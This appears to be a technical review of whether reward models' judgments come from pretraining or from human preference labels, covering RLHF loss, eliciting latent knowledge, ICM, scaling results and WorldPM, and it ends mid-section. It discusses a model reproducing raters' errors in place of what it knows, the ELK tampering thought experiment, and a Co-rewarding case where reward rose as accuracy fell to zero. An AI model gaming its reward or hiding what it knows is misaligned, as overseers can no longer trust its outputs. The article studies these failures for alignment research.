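# Pretrained knowledge and preference labels as sources of a reward model's judgments

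## How a reward model is built and where its judgments can come from

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned text-predicting networks into chat assistants. Human raters compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters can't read every answer the assistant produces in that last stage, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

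A reward model's scores can come from pretraining or from preference labels. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text and picks up facts, arithmetic, manners and opinions. It is then trained on raters' choices between answers, which add patterns of their own. Either source may determine which of two answers the model ranks higher, and the difference matters once raters make mistakes.

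### From predicting words to scoring answers

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, until those predictions are good across a large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer, the unembedding layer, converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

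To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with one that outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 already tuned on example answers, removed its unembedding layer, and trained the model to read a prompt and a response and return a score (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The new output layer, called a head, is tiny. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it was a linear layer (a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state) with weights that started at random values. Some designs, such as the one in *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), first pool the last hidden states into one summary.

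A randomly initialized head contains no information, but the layers below it retain what they learned in pretraining. If the hidden state already separates good answers from bad ones, training only has to find the right weights for the head. Otherwise, training also has to change the layers below so that the hidden state separates them.

Training uses preference labels, each a record of which of two responses a rater judged better. The standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

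$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose (the winner), and $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for response $y$, and $\theta$ are the parameters adjusted in training. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\sigma$ of the score difference is the model's estimate of the chance that a rater picks $y_w$.

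If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater preferred either one is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the response the rater preferred scores two points higher, its predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction the rater chose. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists a transformer (the usual language-model design) with a scalar head, trained on this loss, as the common recipe.

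The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. This is why the InstructGPT team shifted their model's scores to give the example answers their labelers had written an average score of zero. The formula's only information about quality is that the rater chose $y_w$, even if the other response was better.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that output a single number from generative ones, which write a verdict as text, and implicit ones, which derive a score from the probabilities a model gives to its own outputs. Most of the evidence on where judgments come from concerns the single-number type.

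### The size of the two sources

Preference datasets have grown a good deal. The summarization team measured how accuracy scaled on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, with labelers ranking several responses to each. Bai, Jones and colleagues gathered a total of about 162,000 comparisons at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the preference stage of Tülu 3, a fully open training recipe, used roughly a million pairs. The Qwen team collected 15 million pairs from public forums for *WorldPM* (2025), which is near the top of the range.

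Pretraining runs now cover trillions of tokens. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write that pretraining data outstrip preference data "by many orders of magnitude". One of their datasets has about 77,000 pairs, and they cap each sequence at 1,024 tokens. With two sequences per pair, that makes at most 158 million tokens, less than 1/6,000 of a trillion. The raters' choices contain even less information, because a choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so all 77,000 would fit in ten kilobytes.

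These figures make it implausible that the preference labels supplied most of the knowledge the network would need to judge an answer about tax law or organic chemistry. But the ratio doesn't settle which source has more influence, because pretraining involved no scoring, whereas training on the labels adjusts the score directly.

### Latent knowledge and imitation of the rater

Latent knowledge is information that a network holds but doesn't express in its current outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Suppose one sequence ends with a thief tampering with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen after it is gone. To forecast the video correctly,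 the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but its output shows only a diamond.

To get at the missing fact, the developers attach a second head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on easy cases in which people are confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would pass that training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of events into an answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, it gives the answer no.
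- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude. On the same question it gives the answer yes.

If the people who wrote the training answers never made a mistake, the two reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which one training would find. If those people made even a few mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

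A reward model is a pretrained network with a new output head, trained on targets that people supply. This training can have two outcomes, elicitation or imitation of the rater. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new. A reward model trained this way would give the higher score to the response that is better according to its own knowledge. Imitation of the rater means predicting what the rater would say, errors included.

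The thought experiment shows that both outcomes fit the training data, but not that real networks contain anything like a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues assume for convenience a predictor that reasons by tidy probabilistic inference. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found some experimental support for the idea of latent knowledge. They tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's hidden states, usually recovered the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model's output was wrong. Raters' errors, however, have no marker as clear as a keyword.

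The hopeful view of preference labels is that they elicit knowledge the model already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to generate complicated code should intuitively also know whether the code follows the user's instructions, so a supervisor would only need to elicit that judgment, not teach it. They tested this idea by training strong models on a weaker model's labels.

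Pretraining teaches a base model what people approve of as well as what is true, because people wrote much of the pretraining text, including a great many reviews, arguments and complaints. A reward model that imitates its raters may be using this pretrained knowledge of approval, with the labels only indicating that approval is what to predict. Burns and colleagues expect imitation to become a bigger problem, because future models will probably represent human behavior very clearly. That would make a human rater easier to imitate than the small models that stand in for raters in their experiments.

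### A curt right answer against a fluent wrong one

Suppose a user drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h, returns at 60 km/h, and asks for the average speed. One response is just "40 km/h," which is correct because the trip covers 120 km in three hours, two out and one back. The other is a friendly paragraph that describes both legs, says that an average means adding the two speeds and dividing by two, and concludes that the answer is 45 km/h. Most raters, working quickly, choose the second because it looks more helpful and its mistake is a common one.

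A reward model that uses what it learned about speed and distance scores the curt answer higher. If it has instead learned what raters prefer, it scores the paragraph higher, either because it learned that people fall for this particular mistake or because it learned that longer, warmer responses tend to win. The preference label marks the paragraph as better, so the loss on this pair penalizes the model for scoring the correct answer higher.

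Bai and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they tested their reward models on hand-written comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models scored 86% overall, against a reported human average of 75%. The largest model was confidently wrong on three pairs, and in all three the better response admitted ignorance while the worse one sounded thorough but was misleading. In the worst case, about US presidential elections, the models strongly preferred a fluent explanation of the Electoral College to an apology for not knowing. The explanation gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win out of 538.

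Imitation would account for this. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they didn't expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead web links. But Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models had trained only on machine-written responses, so a misleading answer written by a person was unlike anything in the data. The network may also not have had the figure 538 available, or raters may reasonably dislike being told to search for themselves. One pair of responses isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

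One might hope that accuracy figures would. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher, with chance at 50%. Take an invented test set of 1,000 pairs. On 950 of them most raters favor the better response, and on the other 50 a fluent mistake fools most of them. Individual raters are noisy, so let any single label match the majority view three times in four. (Two such raters would agree about 63% of the time, which is roughly what Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers.) Now compare two ideal models:

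| | Pairs | A perfect judge of quality matches the label | A perfect predictor of the majority matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters right | 950 | 75% | 75% |
| Most raters fooled | 50 | 25% | 75% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 72.5% | 75% |

The two models disagree on all 50 of the pairs that matter, but their total scores differ by only 2.5 points. Sampling error alone can shift a score by that much on a test set this small. An evaluator with one reward model sees only one score, say 72.5%, which could come from a flawless judge of quality or a slightly imperfect imitator of the raters. Of the two models, the imitator scores higher because the test labels come from the same raters who made the mistakes.

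Overall accuracy figures make it even harder to tell where a reward model's judgments come from, because they average over very unequal pairs. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) breaks down its safety reward model's accuracy by how strongly raters preferred the winner. The model matched 94.3% of the labels where raters called one response significantly better, and 55.3% where they called the difference negligible or were unsure. In the first group, almost any sensible source of judgment would probably give the same verdict, and in the second, the labels are close to random. Telling the sources apart requires pairs that raters reliably get wrong, and correct answers that don't come from those raters.

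### Base models and instruction-tuned starting models

The starting model is the checkpoint, or saved version of a network, from which a reward model is trained, and it is often not a base model. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with more questions about capitals, because such questions often appear in lists. An instruction-tuned model, which developers have trained further on examples of instructions and responses, answers that it is Paris. Most assistants then go through preference training as well, so they have already been trained on one set of preference labels before release.

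Published experiments begin from at least four kinds of checkpoint:

| Training before the reward model's own labels | Where |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | Burns and colleagues |
| Text prediction, then example answers | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Text prediction, then a preliminary round of comparison data | Bai and colleagues |
| Text prediction, example answers and preference training | Christian and colleagues |

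The term "base model" can hide earlier preference training. Christian and colleagues use it throughout for the model behind each reward model, but the reward models they train start from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT, where "IT" stands for instruction-tuned. Meta and Google had already given these models their own preference training. If reward models built on the two behave differently after training on identical labels, the cause may be the pretraining text or the earlier labels. Christian and colleagues recognize this problem and also examine the purely pretrained versions, which many similar experiments don't do.

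Example answers can also carry raters' preferences. Tülu 3's instruction stage uses about a million examples, most of them synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o, which had itself been through preference training. A checkpoint tuned on these examples has not been trained on preference labels directly, but it has learned to imitate models that raters helped to shape. To isolate what pretraining contributes, researchers have to test a base model's judgment before it is trained on any labels or example answers.

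## What a base model can judge before it sees preference labels

The most direct way to test a base model's judgment is to write a comparison as text and see how the model would continue it. The prompt contains a user's request, two responses marked A and B, and a question about which is better. The researcher then compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. The test doesn't change the model's parameters, so any skill the model shows comes from pretraining.

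### Asking a model which response is better

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used prompts like this to replace human labels about harmful responses. Each prompt began with a few worked examples and included a written principle, such as choosing what a wise and polite person would say. The team tested this on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written. Larger pretrained models were more accurate, and the team judged from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would compete with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, so answers with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Accuracy rose further when larger models wrote out their reasoning first. However, the team generated labels that way with an assistant already trained with RLHF,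 so those labels don't reflect pretraining alone.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on pairs of summaries that human raters had judged with confidence. The smallest model agreed with the raters 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. The models had been instruction-tuned but not yet trained by reinforcement learning. Smaller models also had a stronger position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of its place in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked each question twice, with the responses swapped, and averaged the answers. They then trained one reward model on the largest model's labels and another on human labels, and people liked the resulting summaries equally.

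More recently, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested small open models. They showed a model one response at a time, asked whether it was suitable, and ranked responses by the probability of "Yes". Eight instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters had average accuracies between 60% and 78% on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs for testing reward models. Accuracy varied widely by topic. Gemma 2 2B picked the better response in 91.5% of the math pairs but 35.3% of the chat pairs, well below chance. Llama 3 8B scored 55% on math, while the smaller but newer Llama 3.2 3B scored 98%. These numbers are close to best-case, because Garg and colleagues ran an automated search for the most effective prompt in each category.

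They also found that base models did worse than their instruction-tuned versions.

### Why a direct question understates a base model

A base model might do worse because pretraining gave it less judgment, or because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, report very low scores for base Llama models on three tasks, each of which asks for the label "True" or "False" on a claim:

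- GSM8K verification: whether a worked solution to a grade-school math problem is correct (48%).
- TruthfulQA: whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true (60%).
- Alpaca: whether response A to a user's request is more helpful and harmless than response B (50%).

These zero-shot scores (the prompt contains no examples) are close to chance, even though the team used a prompt Anthropic had carefully tuned for base models.

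Later tests point to the second explanation. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed that the original prompts ended in a stray space. In the text Llama models were trained on, a standalone space mostly comes before a number, so the models tended to continue with digits. Removing the space helped a little, but adding examples helped far more, even with randomly assigned labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought Llama 3.1 70B to within one percentage point of its score with correctly labelled examples.

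A random label carries no information about which response is better, so the example can only have shown the model the task and the answer format. The ability to compare the two responses must have come from pretraining. Correct labels did help on math, where accuracy on GSM8K plateaued at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), developed by the team that reported those low zero-shot scores, is a more elaborate way of getting at the same ability. It starts with unlabelled claims and searches for the set of True and False labels that is most coherent as a whole, as judged by the base model. The researchers then train the model on those labels.

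ICM gives every candidate set of labels a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D), \qquad \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

$D$ is now the set of claims with their current labels. Each claim $x_i$ has a label $y_i$. For each term of the sum, the program puts all the other claims and their labels into a prompt, adds $x_i$ at the end, and reads off the probability the model gives $y_i$. Wen and colleagues call the total mutual predictability. It is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, which should happen when all the labels follow one idea the model already has.

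Labels that were all True would also be easy to guess, so $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions between labels. On Alpaca, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and on GSM8K two solutions with different answers can't both be right. Each contradictory pair counts twice because the sum includes both orders. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

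1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity every label in a row has the same one.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Contradictory pairs | $U$ |
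|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | 2 | −25.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | 0 | −240.8 |

The last row scores far below the others because it favors honesty on one subject and cheating on the other. The first and third rows are mirror images, and neither contains contradictions. In this example, only the meaning of "harmless" learned in pretraining separates them. All-True is a close second because its two contradictory pairs subtract only four points, while the predictability term is in the tens. That imbalance probably explains why the team found that many contradictions remained after maximizing $U$ and added a separate step to repair them.

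Two thousand claims have $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so ICM looks for a good one by trial and error:

1. It labels eight claims at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It draws another claim, strongly favoring unlabelled ones with a logical link to claims already in the set, and gives it the label the model finds more probable in light of the current set.
3. If the new label clashes with an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
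4. It recalculates $U$ and keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount $|\Delta|$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by two points at the first step, and about a 21% chance after a thousand steps. Accepting such changes early lets it recover from a bad start, and it can also correct old mistakes because it can draw a labelled claim again. It needs two to four steps per claim on average. Even when the researchers set all the starting labels to be wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

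### How good the labels are

After the search, the researchers trained the base model on ICM's labels and compared it with the same model trained on other labels, including gold labels, which a benchmark treats as correct. The GSM8K models had 8 billion parameters and the others had 70 billion.

| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Trained on human-supplied or gold labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
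|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 48% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (crowd) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, the label-free model scores within about a point of the model trained on gold labels. On Alpaca, the task closest to ordinary reward modelling, it beats the model trained on crowdworkers' choices by 2.5 points, and Wen and colleagues describe it as on par with gold labels. The Alpaca test set has 933 items, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points and this lead is only suggestive. The gold answers on Alpaca are majority votes among four human raters, so a model could score well by knowing what most people would choose, which a single crowdworker's label reflects only noisily.

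The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because ICM's consistency rule for that dataset used the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that one obviously false answer can then determine the labels of several others for which the model's predictions are uncertain. For example, four claims in the dataset name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The benchmark labels all four false, so the rule requires them to share a label. Since the claims contradict one another, the model is unlikely to label them all true, which pushes the search towards the right labels. TruthfulQA would otherwise have been the most useful of the three tasks for telling truth from popular belief.

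The model may also have memorized the answers, since public benchmarks may appear in the pretraining text. The team replies that zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and that they had put the questions in a new format. The near-chance accuracy is weak evidence against memorization, because a model that doesn't recognize the task will score near chance whether or not it has memorized the answers.

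In another experiment, the task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five paid annotators got 60% right. ICM reached about 80%, the same as gold labels. The model can't have learned this skill from raters who were so much worse at it, and no one had trained it on the dataset's labels. The ability may be easier to bring out than this experiment suggests, since Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the base model by simply asking.

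Their larger finding was that most of ICM is unnecessary on these datasets. They tried bootstrapping, a method that needs less compute, in which the model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples in the next. Bootstrapping with a consistency rule recovered 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold-labelled examples. When they ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. The original team confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar trouble. So the case for latent judgment in base models doesn't depend on ICM, which seems fragile.

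### An assistant trained on label-free rewards

Anthropic's team also used ICM to train a chat assistant. Because the conversations could be thousands of tokens long, they replaced ICM's very long prompt with repeated training. The base model labels all the pairs, and the program splits them into groups. A copy of the model trained on the other groups then relabels each group. The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs this way with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

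A production reward model built on the larger Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' answers. Their average scores were level, but the label-free assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on reasoning tasks with clear answers. The reward model is not an ideal judge for this comparison. If Anthropic trained it on human preferences, as seems likely, it would tend to favor the assistant trained on human labels, but it may also share tendencies from pretraining with the label-free one.

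On RewardBench, the label-free model trained on 512 pairs averaged 63% when built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 74% when built on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs, it averaged 69% and 79%. On Haiku, this was slightly better than the model trained on 5,000 human labels, but on Sonnet it was worse. Much of the difference comes from two difficult parts of the benchmark, one of chat and one of math, where most of the reward models were near chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

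An earlier version of the work, which Anthropic published in June 2025, used only Haiku and found that the label-free assistant was preferred in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Both versions used production-grade human labels, but when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Haiku, the two sides tied. Labels helped the stronger base model more in these experiments, though one might have expected it to need them less.

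### Moral judgments

In January 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to ethics in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. One of their datasets was the Commonsense Norm Bank, which collects crowdworkers' verdicts on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time for all four base models, more often than the chat versions of the same models did when prompted. On ETHICS, a benchmark organized by moral theory, the gains were uneven. Base Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant.

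They also trained a reward model on 4,000 examples labelled by ICM, used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model's accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained against the human-label version, although their description of the comparisons doesn't specify who or what judged them.

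A high score on the Norm Bank shows that a base model can predict ordinary moral opinion. The Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, with no claim that they were right. The ability to predict these opinions is useful in a reward model, but it doesn't establish the conclusion of Alizadeh and colleagues that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning. Pretraining text is full of moral opinions, so the scores would look the same whether the model was reasoning or recalling what people say.

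One of their results is probably due in part to the form of the test. They used 8,094 statements that pair rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, and counted a failure whenever a model denied a group its right. Base models failed on 12% of the statements, chat models on about 10%, and ICM on 4%. The correct label depends only on the right, not on the group, so the test's design makes the coherent answer the correct one. ICM searches for mutually predictable labels, which will tend to smooth out differences between groups.

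### When the coherent answer is the wrong one

ICM's score does not measure correctness. Its search finds whatever idea best organizes the claims according to the base model, and Wen and colleagues constructed a case where this has to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one used the word. ICM did no better than guessing. The base model can judge to some extent whether a poem is good, but only labels could have conveyed this person's taste. Real preference data contain many preferences of this kind, such as a company's house style or a rule about when to refuse a request.

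The failure in the sun example is harmless because accuracy is only at chance. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied cases where another idea is more prominent than the one the researcher wants. They took pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a note that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The note lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. A person's agreement is apparently far more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, and this kind of feature matters in preference data.

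They then used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The labels also matched political leaning when the prompt asked about it, so the methods had found the same concept both times, largely regardless of the question.

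Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM, along with several methods that read the hidden states, and left out anything that involves fine-tuning. So the exact size of the drop may not carry over to ICM or to larger models. But nothing in ICM's score would prevent a similar drop, since labels that follow political leaning can be as predictable from one another as labels that follow the facts, without contradicting each other.

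Suppose a reward model's dataset contains hundreds of average-speed problems like the round trip in the previous section, and its base model has absorbed the popular mistake. Labelling every answer that makes this mistake "True" would be coherent, because the labels would predict one another and never contradict each other on the same problem. Shrivastava and colleagues doubt that their simple techniques will draw superhuman knowledge out of very strong models, partly because the techniques may fail wherever a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong. A person checking the labels would probably share the belief.

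Label-free methods have two other weaknesses, and the second matters more for reward models. The first is that they did badly at spotting malicious computer commands when 99% or more of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem, because every pair can appear in both orders, which makes exactly half of the resulting claims true. The second is that the methods can give confident scores to questions without a right answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with contested political claims, the methods scored the political claims about as confidently as the math. A reward model trained on such labels would score some responses well above others when the scores should be nearly equal.

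*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers some theory relevant to these failures. It proves that choosing the most coherent behavior is equivalent to choosing the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and that self-improvement works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. Preference data usually comes from people rating responses, so a base model could meet this condition just by predicting approval well.

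Coherence is an even less reliable training signal when the model being trained can change it. One experiment in *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewarded a base model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to math problems. The accuracy of those majority answers rose briefly and then fell to zero, while the reward rose quickly and stayed high. ICM avoids the worst of this by finalizing its labels before reinforcement learning starts.

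All these failures are hard to notice because developers use label-free methods where trustworthy labels don't exist, so they have no test set that would show a drop in accuracy. A person still has to choose the claim to be judged and the consistency rule, and check that the model has understood the request. Wen and colleagues accept that people would have to stay involved for these reasons.

The amount of training data also matters. The ICM experiments on the public benchmarks used about 2,000 to 2,500 training examples, too few for gold labels to have much of an advantage. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number to around 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on gold labels gained about ten percentage points. Their label-free methods gained less, mostly nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. They think larger training runs probably teach the model something new as well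 as eliciting what it already knew.

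## How accuracy grows with model size and with the number of labels

Developers can compare the contributions of pretraining and preference labels by varying a reward model's size and its number of labels separately. Larger networks retain more from pretraining, and extra labels add more of the raters' choices. If accuracy on new response pairs rises mainly with size, pretraining is probably the main source of the model's judgments. The comparison is imperfect because a larger network may also learn more from each label.

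### Anthropic's formula

Bai and colleagues trained reward models from seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Each reward model saw every comparison only once, so its accuracy partway through training also indicates what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the crowdworkers' helpfulness comparisons, the team fitted this formula:

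$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would score 72%. The formula doesn't specify the base of "log", which could be $e$, the more common convention in machine learning, or 10.

| Change | Gain if the log is natural | Gain if the log is base 10 |
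|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Ten times the labels | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| From 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |

On either reading, using ten times as many labels raises accuracy about 2.1 times as much as using ten times as many parameters. Doubling the labels raises accuracy as much as making the network 4.4 times larger.

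All these gains are small, but noisy labels narrow the range of accuracy a model can reach. On the invented test set in the first section, even a model that always predicted the majority's preference scored only 75%, so a model at 72% may have little room to improve.

The formula also leaves out a stage of training. Bai and colleagues trained the models on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on crowdworkers' choices. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced this step, preference-model pretraining, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). According to *WorldPM*, they found that it lets a model learn more from a small set of human labels and that the benefit carries over to different preference datasets. However, they had only about 5,000 human comparisons to test it on, and the test pairs came from the same source as the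 training pairs. $D$ counts only the crowdworkers' comparisons, so its coefficient measures the effect of adding labels after a model has already learned from these sites what people tend to approve of.

The trend was less regular when Bai and colleagues trained the same models on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. It changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and they couldn't find a simple formula for it. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote them might miss differences that one of similar size can detect.

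Mixing helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels also made the trends less predictable. The two kinds of label often conflict, and a model trained on only one kind scored much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less affected by the conflict. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. A larger network seems better able to learn when to favor help and when to favor refusal, though this advantage barely shows in a single accuracy figure.

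### Fifteen million forum votes

Anthropic's data went up to about 100,000 helpfulness comparisons. In *WorldPM*, the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, labeling the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred.

They then measured the loss, as defined in the first section, on twelve test sets the models hadn't trained on. The results depended on the kind of test.

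| Kind of test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed responses (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Questions with checkable answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

Some of the flawed responses contain inserted factual errors, and others read well but are off topic or incomplete. On these sets the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data lowered it by roughly the same percentage. The second group of tests uses responses from strong language models, checked against known answers in coding, math, science and instruction following. The 7B model improved on basic coding problems and instruction following, but its loss rose on GPQA, a set of graduate-level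 science questions.

After training on the same votes, the 72B model learned to prefer correct answers but the 1.5B model did not, so the votes can't have supplied the whole ability.

The subjective sets use choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare anonymous assistants), by trained annotators, and by GPT-4. The Qwen team thinks part of the problem is style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, the first figure barely changed and the second rose slowly. The model had first learned to prefer longer answers, and it needed millions of pairs to learn the exceptions. Its choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did, but the correlation weakened with more data and in larger models.

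A model that has stopped favoring length will lose points on a test whose labels reward length. That fits the results on Chatbot Arena's and GPT-4's labels, which changed a lot after adjusting for length and formatting. But the adjustment made little difference on the trained annotators' labels, and the loss on those didn't improve with more data either. After the adjustment, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the two human-labelled sets but was still slightly behind on GPT-4's. The team says it is an open question why more data didn't help, and suspects that forum votes conflict with the test labels in other ways.

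The 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. The team calls this a "moment of epiphany" and suggests that the model had found a more general way of representing preferences. If so, labels can teach a large model something new very late in training. But the team describes the drop in only one run, so it could be an accident of that run.

### Votes from the mathematics board

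The Qwen team also tested whether the subject of the labels matters. They trained the 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and measured its pairwise accuracy, in percent, on general preference benchmarks.

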